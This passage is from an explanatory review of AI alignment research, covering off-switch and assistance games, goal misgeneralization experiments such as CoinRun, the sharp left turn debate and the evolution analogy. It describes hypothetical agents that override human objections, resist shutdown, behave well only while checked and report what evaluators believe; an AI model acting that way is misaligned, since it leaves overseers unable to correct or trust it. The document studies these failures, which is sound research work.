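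None of this hurts people if the robot's confidence is justified. In the 99% example, 84% of the objections it overrides are mistakes, and overriding them all makes the human better off on average. But if the robot is 99% sure when it should be only 70% sure, it still acts every time. That is worth 1 on average, while deferring to the same human would have been worth 6.35. The robot can't detect this loss from its own calculations, because they use the 99% figure.

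In 2022 Russell and Yudkowsky argued about whether a robot could stay wrong in this way. Scott Alexander published the exchange that year in his essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. When its makers are about to switch it off, they point out that they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

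Russell replied that this AI must have started out certain that people wanted paperclips of some colour. He argued that with a sensible prior (the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence), it would act cautiously and ask permission while it was unsure. Even if the prior left out people's true preferences, it might include preferences only 0.1% different, and pursuing those would still give people at least 99.9% of the value.

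Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops asking when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expected this average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone could currently write down.

Russell's 99.9% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it measures the error by how much value people lose. An error that looks small in the reward function can cause a much larger loss of value, as in Van Roy's three-state example.

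Russell had a stronger reply to the complaint that his design only moves the problem, since someone still has to specify how the AI should infer preferences. He compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody can do in their head, though people can write an algorithm and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he worried that an agent with a faulty rule would resist having it repaired, just as the original Nanny would resist a change to its goal.

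### A plus sign in place of a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming mistake produces such an agent. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do.

In 10% of cases, however, the robot's reward function has a plus sign where the minus should be. This robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, even if it learns θ perfectly. The human loses 50 in half of those cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. This outweighs any possible gain, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

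Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no value in obeying it. Carey goes on to try several repairs:

- **Hard-wiring the robot to obey a shutdown command.** The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its reward by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route.
- **Paying the robot a large reward for shutting down.** A robot with the correct reward function then shuts down too, and does no useful work.
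- **Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something. If the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding it, for example by putting the switch's parts to another use, the repair fails.

Carey also considers a trial period, an idea from earlier work by Smitha Milli and colleagues. The robot obeys at first, and later acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's orders accurately. A robot that can't tell a good action from a similar bad one could pass this test perfectly. It treats the two as the same action, so it correctly predicts that the human will choose that action every time, and then performs the bad version forever once the trial ends.

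Carey built these examples to make the design fail, and they don't show how often such errors would occur. But they use the kind of fault that an off switch is meant to handle. Carey suggested a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. He thought such a system was feasible, but it would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

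### Agents that keep deferring

Even with a correct model, deference depends on the details of the game. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post, extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off. Obeying earns 0. Staying on and using the good action for the remaining 99 rounds earns 99, so the robot stays on. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this. The robot then has no reason to ignore an order to switch off, because a human who wanted it to try something else would have said "wait". But if each question takes up the human's time, the robot will sometimes act without asking.

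An agent may also know things that people don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

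| Computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say no on the old system and yes on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by not always deferring, even though the human is perfectly rational.

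Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. Partial remedies can backfire, since giving the human a little more information sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. This is a particular problem for superintelligence, which would know a great deal that it couldn't fully explain to anyone.

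*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In a simplified version of its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants B.

The person puts a block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reasons that someone building A would always do this and someone building B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises from 20% to 33%, so B still seems more likely, and it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have inferred B as well. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below a third, the person has no way to get shape A.

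Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that people choose moves in order to be understood. Someone who wanted shape B would have put a block on top, since only B needs one there. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, and it completes the right shape unless it initially gave A zero probability. Their proof covers games in which every possible goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. It also assumes that the person is fully rational and signals as the robot expects. A robot that changes its beliefs this quickly could be misled by a careless move.

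Another design does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a design by Nayebi (2025) that ranks an agent's values instead of adding them up and provably meets formal criteria for corrigibility. If accepting shutdown ranks above the task, learning more about the task never gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, which avoids the problem of fully updated deference. Developers would still have to define shutdown correctly and make sure the agent had that ranking.

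### What has to be right before the agent starts learning

Russell's design shows that a capable agent can coherently want people to be able to stop it. The agent's goal already refers to its makers' wishes, as Loosemore's argument required. Its makers don't have to write down what people want, but they must supply a prior and a model of how people's behaviour depends on their preferences. Nobody has an established way to build either into a neural network. Russell conceded only that this was a problem for deep learning, and suggested that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will in practice tend to have settled goals rather than this kind of uncertainty. Some researchers hope instead that rewarding deference directly in training could make corrigibility stable.

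The agent's prior has to include something close to what people actually want, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Even a very broad prior may not include it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the agent in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. People who want different things on different days, or who want something without wanting its consequences, may not fit any utility function in the prior.

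The agent's model of human behaviour matters just as much, since the same behaviour can fit many preferences. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* imagines an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are embarrassed about their plain tastes.

More feedback can make this kind of error worse. Suppose an agent believes that people protest 60% of the time when a plan would benefit them, because they fear change, and 50% of the time when it would harm them. Each protest multiplies the agent's odds that a plan is good by 60/50, or 1.2. If the agent starts with even odds, 20 independent protests bring it to about 38 to 1 in favour of the plan.

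## Why might the world correct false beliefs but not wrong goals?

The agent that counted protests in favour of its plan had a false belief about people, and more experience might reveal the mistake. For example, if the agent expected the protesters to vote for the plan later, the result would show that it had misread them. An agent with a wrong goal may never be surprised in this way, because it can predict everything correctly and still pursue something its makers didn't want.

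The claim that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals is central to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he wrote. Training measures the error and adjusts the system. Since there is only one world to learn about, the adjustment tends to fit with what else the system has learned. But if a goal matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere, no prediction fails and training has nothing to adjust. Many such goals are possible, and an agent that thought carefully about its goal would see no reason to give it up.

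Yudkowsky also argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. The same ways of reasoning work in many fields, so a system that learns them in training can use them on problems it has never met. He thinks good goals have no equally simple core, and concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that what a system can do carries over to situations outside training more than the match between its goals and the intended ones does. He thinks people could work out alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but expects that the first failure with a powerful enough system would leave no chance to try again.

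### Evidence about beliefs and evidence about goals

Suppose a system believes that an event has a probability of 0.9, when the true figure is 0.5. Each time the event happens, it counts in favour of the 0.9 belief over a rival belief of 0.5, by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each time the event fails to happen, it counts against the 0.9 belief by a factor of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both results are equally common, so the average loss per observation, in natural logarithms, is:

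½ × ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

After 20 observations, ten of each kind, the odds on the 0.9 belief have fallen by a factor of about 27,000. A system that started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of 0.9 would end at about 27 to 1 against it.

If two goals lead to the same act in each of 1,000 training cases, each case multiplies the odds between them by 1, so the odds never change. If the learner's built-in preferences favour the wrong goal by 9 to 1 at the start, the odds are still 9 to 1 at the end. A neural network doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but its training has the same limitation. Two versions of a network that give the same outputs in every training case get the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish between them.

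A single case in which the two goals usually lead to different actions can change this. Suppose an agent with the intended goal would do the right thing in that case 99% of the time, and an agent with the wrong goal 1% of the time. If training rewards the right thing, the odds of the intended goal are multiplied by 99, going from 9 to 1 against to 11 to 1 in favour.

Two theories of physics that agree about every experiment so far keep their prior odds, just as two goals that agree about every case so far do. When an agent meets a case where the theories predict different results, it sees which prediction comes true. But when the two goals call for different actions, the agent acts on the goal it has. If it is competent, it gets what it was aiming for, and the result gives it no evidence that it should have aimed for something else. The goal therefore goes uncorrected unless someone is watching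 and steps in.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave a version of the argument in which growing capability also damages alignment that developers already have. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and he compares good capabilities to a well that systems tend to slide into. Because those lessons help with almost any goal, there is no similar pull towards the goal a system's makers prefer.

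Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games. The AI follows objectives given in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. OpenMind decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes what Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which its skills start working far outside the situations it was trained in. Its training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but its training to accept shutdown stops working because an agent can't achieve much once it has been shut down.

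This goes beyond the arithmetic, which shows only that the odds between two goals stay the same. Soares's argument requires capability to push against the intended behaviour, and his main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. His prediction is also hard to test early. He says in advance that good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way. He might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he hopes to recognise those levels when he sees them. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

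### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has a related problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Someone who is indifferent to every outcome loses nothing by making coffee or by pouring it on the floor, so no record of their behaviour can rule out indifference.

Even unlimited data can leave some reward functions indistinguishable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, works out which ones for various kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a door. Adding 1 for each step towards the door and subtracting 1 for each step away gives every route to the door from the same starting point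 the same total bonus, so the best route doesn't change. Similarly, when people compare two stretches of behaviour of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals by the same amount, so the predicted choice doesn't change.

Ambiguity between two reward functions is more serious when they recommend the same behaviour only in the situations seen so far than when they do so in every situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) take this distinction from earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, and argue that the more serious kind can also arise when developers train an agent on a correctly specified reward.

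All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. A chess player who loses every game in ten moves might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't settle what they want. We could explain a person's behavior by supposing that they want the opposite of what they seem to want and always choose the worst way to get it. This explanation is almost as simple as the natural one, because it takes little more than two extra minus signs to write down. An observer therefore has to make assumptions about how people make mistakes, as Russell's preference-learning agents do.

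Developers can choose an agent's training situations and rewards as well as observe its behaviour, but these choices can still leave its goal undetermined. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. They prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, provided that the two goals differ greatly outside training and that training may produce any agent that does well in it.

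In one example, developers train an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The AI could learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the engineer would say. Both behaviors get a perfect score in training, but they give different answers about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues contrast this with a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that can do well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. That theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Together, the two results are a precise version of Yudkowsky's contrast, in which broad competence requires an accurate picture of the world but is compatible with more than one goal.

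The result about goals shows only what training *may* produce. It assumes that training does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well, but real training does favour some, for instance because they are simpler. If it happens to favour agents with the intended goal, the ambiguity does no harm. The proof therefore doesn't show how often training goes wrong, and finding out requires experiments.

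### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments demonstrating goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the task exactly. In every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the far right.

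The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, by bumping into it.

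Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In those levels, getting the coin and going right require different actions, and only getting the coin is rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

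Langosco and colleagues got similar results in other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless |

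In the cheese maze, the researchers also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent got better at finding the cheese as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner was no longer a perfect strategy. The simple odds calculation predicts a faster change, so a few informative cases may not always be enough to correct a wrong goal.

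The CoinRun agent also had two parts that learned different things. An "actor" chose its moves, and a "critic" estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates guided the actor's training. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to run right.

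These agents were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers chose training levels that left the goal ambiguous. The experiments show that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the intended goal, but they don't show how often developers who want to avoid the problem will run into it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several methods of choosing training levels in similar games, and finds that the method also affects whether the agent learns an unintended goal. Agents that did learn one still pursued it competently.

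### How an early goal survives later training

Developers usually train current AI models in several stages, so later training might remove a wrong goal left over from an earlier stage. Brown and Young tested this in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of those agents to reach a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in new mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs of objects.

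The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training hadn't required this. A single score for each object predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues' agent had chosen the yellow gem for its colour, so it isn't obvious in advance which feature an agent will follow.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features the second object didn't have. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the others. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses can keep earning the reward by looking for crosses, so training doesn't change that goal and the agent has little reason to learn about black.

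Brown and Young also built a model, with only a few variables, of how an agent's preferences change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training that weren't used to fit it. If something similar worked for large AI models, developers could anticipate a wrong goal and add the training cases that would expose it.

### Tests on language models

A language model's training text covers far more situations than a maze agent will ever meet. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether good behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another in OpenAI's models, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning (training on rewards) with training on invented conversations, where it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.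 A comparison model got the same amount of training, all of the usual kind.

The researchers tested both models on 53 evaluations built independently of the new conversations. Some were public and others were OpenAI's own, and they covered topics such as deception, cheating on tests and health advice. The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

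They then used only conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations. On a coding test that uses impossible tasks to elicit cheating, the model's score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Health conversations have little in common with coding tasks, so the model had apparently learned something more general than how to talk to patients.

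The improvement depended on what was rewarded. Rewarding the good traits significantly improved the model's results on seven of ten evaluations. When the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten.

This is good evidence that feedback on values can affect behaviour well beyond the cases people grade. Those effects can also be harmful. In the experiments that inspired the study, models trained to write insecure code began to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The evaluations measure behaviour, so they can't fully distinguish a model that aims to be honest from one that aims to do whatever graders of this sort reward, because the two would differ only where no grader could tell.

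### The case that alignment generalizes further

Yudkowsky's critics object that developers decide what training penalises. If half of a model's training examples reward good conduct, then training penalises a wrong preference just as much as a wrong belief about chemistry. Training can also refine a goal that the model has only partly learned. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can still be penalised for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding, which teaches it a more nuanced idea of honesty. On this view, "reality" has no special role, since a system learns from whatever its training measures.

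Feedback does put pressure on an agent's goals in the cases that developers grade. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the pressure is limited to those cases, and that a capable agent might know which ones they are. Suppose an AI's real goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and it expects its developers to change that goal if they find out. It has good reason to behave exactly as they want for as long as they are checking. In the coin game, moving the coin exposed the wrong goal because it had matched the right one only by coincidence. This AI would match the intended behaviour on purpose, so extra graded cases would not change the odds that it has the right goal.

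In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that alignment probably generalizes further because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the part that predicts how people will rate an answer is often a small addition to a much larger model. Language models have also gained a good understanding of human values from text, because people write about their values so often.

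Millidge adds that caution is simpler for values than for skills. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, usually without losing much. No similar assumption would let an AI build a working bridge if it wasn't sure how.

If he is right, most of the work of alignment is done once a model understands people, and developers only have to connect its behaviour to what it knows. That might take very little information. If a model has a million concepts, developers could identify the intended one with 20 yes-or-no judgements, provided each ruled out half of the remaining candidates, since 2^20 is just over a million. This would explain how a few thousand ratings can redirect a model that learned from billions of words.

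Some candidate goals are much harder to rule out than others. "What people want" and "what the graders would approve of" give the same answer whenever the graders are right, so correct judgements can't distinguish them. When the graders are wrong, their judgements match only the second, which is the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that does as well as possible in training will report what the evaluator believes, even where the agent knows better.

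Millidge also concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from trained habit rather than explicit planning. He notes that an AI optimising hard against the part that judges it might find outcomes that score well but are bad. His argument makes it likely that capable models will understand human values, which Yudkowsky already accepted in his dispute with Hibbard, but it gives less reason to think the models will act on those values.

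*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, responds to the experiments. Thorstad grants that goals will misgeneralize to some degree, but expects the range and likelihood of such errors to shrink as systems become more capable and meet more kinds of situation, much as they do in people. He thinks a model that has read about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to hoard keys than an agent that has only ever played one game. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests.

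The answer shows that the model understood the game, but it doesn't show what the model would do while playing. A defender of Thorstad could say that the gap between understanding and action is smaller for language models than for other agents, since the same network that explains the right move also chooses it. The coin experiments also support him, because a modest amount of the right variety in training was enough to fix the agent. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding such variety deliberately, including examples in which a model reasons about its own goals and reaches conclusions its developers like.

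Thorstad's larger point is that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the severity needed for an AI to disempower humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Soares would reply that severe cases couldn't have appeared yet, because the sharp left turn hasn't happened. That reply is consistent, but it means the absence of severe cases can't count against his view, and someone who doesn't already share that view has little reason to adopt it.

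### Faults that repair themselves

The case against Millidge and Thorstad can start from the small mistakes developers make all the time, without assuming a sudden jump in ability. An AI can still learn a lot about steering from a driving simulator with the wrong friction, and some practice on real roads will correct the remaining errors. Almost any difficult task rewards clear thinking, so developers can design the task badly and still end up with a more capable system. But an AI trained on slightly wrong judgements about how to treat people learns slightly wrong values, and more driving practice won't correct them.

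A capable agent repairs many of its own faults. Suppose an AI has accidentally picked up the belief that every month has 30 days and a desire for its users to depend on it. The false belief will make its schedules go wrong, and it will find and correct the error without help from its developers, because the error gets in the way of whatever it is trying to do. It may also notice that it encourages people to depend on it, but whether it treats this as a fault to fix will depend on what else it values.

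If the AI also wants to be the kind of system its developers intended, it has a reason to remove the unwanted desire. An agent with mostly good values might then improve itself, roughly as Loosemore hoped. But its developers first have to give it that wish and make it strong enough to outweigh the AI's other desires. They don't have to do anything similar to make the AI want an accurate calendar.

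This asymmetry seems real, and it is the most convincing part of Yudkowsky's argument. But the asymmetry doesn't imply that the remaining errors in a model's values will be large, or that they will grow as the model becomes more capable. A small, stable fault in an otherwise decent system might do limited harm.

### What the two sides predict differently

Both sides can agree that capable models will understand what people want and that varied training removes many mistaken goals. They disagree about how models will act in situations where nobody has graded their behaviour. Thorstad expects that as models become more capable, they will act on the wrong goal in a shrinking share of these situations. Soares expects the share to look small for a while and then rise sharply.

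To test whether capabilities generalize further than goals, researchers have to count two kinds of failure separately, as Langosco and colleagues did. If an agent is meant to reach a coin, falling into a pit on the way shows a lack of skill, while jumping the pit and running past the coin shows the wrong goal. The view that capabilities generalize further would gain support if greater ability reduced skill failures much faster than wrong-goal failures.

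Friedl and colleagues' coding example suggests a way to test this with models that people can still check. Researchers could train models of increasing ability on code that an ordinary engineer can judge, then ask them about subtle bugs that only the researchers know about. A model that has learned to report the truth will mention the bugs it finds, but one that has learned to predict the engineer's judgement will find the same bugs and call the code correct. The test would still miss a model like the pi calculator if the model detected that the researchers already knew the answers.

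## Did natural selection keep human goals tied to reproduction?

Experiments on today's models can't settle what happens when an agent's abilities grow far beyond what its training covered, so both sides argue about a past case, human evolution. For billions of years, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes. It produced humans, the only species known to have general intelligence, but many people now use contraception to avoid pregnancy.

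Selection acts on results, much as training does. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives the example of peppered moths in a sooty city. If a light moth has 300 offspring and 1% survive to breed, its fitness is 3. A gene for dark wings that raises survival to 1.33% gives its carriers a fitness of 4. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths make up 88% of the population after seven generations. Inclusive genetic fitness also counts the help an animal gives to relatives who carry the same genes.

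### Chocolate and contraception

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses humans to argue that training a system hard on an exact measure doesn't make that measure its goal. People don't try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, and for most of history nobody had heard of it. They want food, sex, comfort and children, and in ancestral conditions those desires led to descendants. His earlier essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* points out that human taste buds suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now use them to choose chocolate.

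Yudkowsky also argues that human behaviour stayed tied to reproduction even after farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities. The tie broke only later, he says, when new technology, including contraception, arrived much faster than selection could respond. People were also reflecting more on themselves and learning more from their culture, so several things that had kept behaviour tied to reproduction failed together. He expects many safety methods to fail together in the same way after a rapid gain in AI capability.

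Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, uses thought experiments to argue that people don't pursue genetic fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and to adjust your attractiveness so that you don't lose any mates. If fitness were your goal, you would accept. In another, your children move their minds into silicon and leave their genomes behind. Most parents would still love them, even though almost everything would be lost as measured by gene copies.

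Everyday behaviour also suggests that human goals did not stay tied to reproduction. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, remarks that people who wanted to maximise their fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. He adds that most countries are well below the replacement rate of about 2.1 births per woman.

Soares thinks it should be uncontroversial that people don't maximise fitness, but he accepts that the lesson for AI is more debatable. He argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value their genes, the future would not be particularly good. On the savanna, people's love for their children helped spread their genes, but that link weakens as people gain more options. An AI with far more options could pursue its goals in ways that depart much further from human values.

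### Does selection aim at anything?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the common objection that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for humans to betray. The essay concedes that the argument can be restated by comparing evolution to a loss function, which doesn't have goals either.

Sotala doubts that comparison too. He imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and lets them breed more often. The gene for light wings ends up with a higher fitness than the gene for dark wings, but the breeder was selecting for light wings, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was. In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths spread in England's polluted cities during the Industrial Revolution, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner. Someone training an AI to classify pictures would keep the criterion fixed, so Sotala expects the AI to stick more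 closely to what its training selected for.

A critic replied in the comments that the breeder's choice of colour determines fitness, whereas in the wild, survival and reproduction determine which colour spreads. Similarly, a program learning to play Go is always rewarded for winning, although the tactics that work change as its opponents improve. This seems right, so "fitness" is a reasonable name for what selection favours, even if the traits that provide it change.

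Sotala also objects that human goals have changed less than the contraception story suggests. People limited family size long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, researchers recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers do, because foragers' children are a burden well into their teens, while farmers can put theirs to work. Sotala thinks people still weigh children against other things in much the same way they always have. He cites a 2022 study in which 78% of those polled either had children or wanted them.

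The argument from evolution does not depend on human desires having changed, and they may well have stayed the same. A forager who can carry only one small child at a time may raise more survivors by having fewer babies. A couple in a rich country could raise six children to adulthood but might choose to have one. The same way of weighing children against other things can therefore increase the forager's fitness and reduce the couple's.

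In his exchange with the critic, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument, which is that a goal instilled by a process because of its effects may stop having those effects when circumstances change. He rejected the strong version, which is that the human case gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart catastrophically from what its makers intended. The critic thought the weak version was enough to justify worrying about a sharp left turn.

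Sotala's division fits the evidence. One case is enough to prove that a powerful feedback process can produce an intelligent agent whose goals differ from the criterion that shaped it, but not to show how often this happens. Human evolution also isn't a clear example of goals becoming unrecognisable, because people remain fairly attached to having children.

### Learning rules and learned minds

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that natural selection and AI training act on different things. Selection changes genes, which set up a brain and its ways of learning. The brain then learns from experience, and most of what it learns is lost at death. AI training adjusts the learned mind directly.

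Pope uses this difference to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. For most animals, all that learning is lost when the animal dies. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, keeping even a ten-thousandth of what they learned was enough to make progress about 100,000 times faster than selection alone. AI developers have no comparable untapped source of progress, because they already use most of their computing power to train the model itself.

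He also denies that modern humans are like a trained system meeting unfamiliar situations. An ancient forager and a modern office worker each learned from birth in their own surroundings, so they are more like two separate training runs. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, faced its new levels without further training.

According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's result would have to do three things:

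- build a learner whose own reward makes no mention of human values
- give it about a billion times more learning than the outer process that designs it
- let it run without supervision

He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents.

Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't fully explain contraception. Many adults who had grown up without the pill started taking it when it became available, so the change in behavior didn't require a new training run. Their goals may not have changed, but with the pill, acting on those goals was less likely to lead to children. On Pope's account, the brain learns from innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweet food, and none of these rewards is for fitness itself. The closest parallel in AI is therefore a proxy reward that stops tracking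 the intended outcome. Developers who can reward the outcome itself avoid that problem, although the CoinRun agent still learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

Newer training methods may make AI training more like natural selection. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether training a model on very long chains of reasoning revives the analogy, since the model does a lot of reasoning between updates. Another commenter replied that developers can still train on the reasoning itself, whereas selection responds only to how many descendants an animal leaves. The model also starts each problem with what it has already learned about human values, while a baby has to learn them from scratch.

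### Ev returns after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how people will probably build advanced AI, and had already argued this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). His review matches the parts differently:

| Humans | AI development |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running a model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
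| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained model's behaviour |
| Evolution | An automated search for better training settings or network designs, if developers run one |

By this comparison, AI development most resembles evolution when developers use an automated search to find the learning method. If they write the method themselves and use it to train one large model, most of the work corresponds to learning within a single human lifetime.

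Byrnes thinks the human case still contains a warning, and he retells it without evolution. In his version, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She can't make fitness their explicit goal, so she gives them a learning brain and a set of innate rewards. Pain is unpleasant, sugar tastes good to a hungry person, and new places are interesting. She tests them in Africa, where they behave much as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

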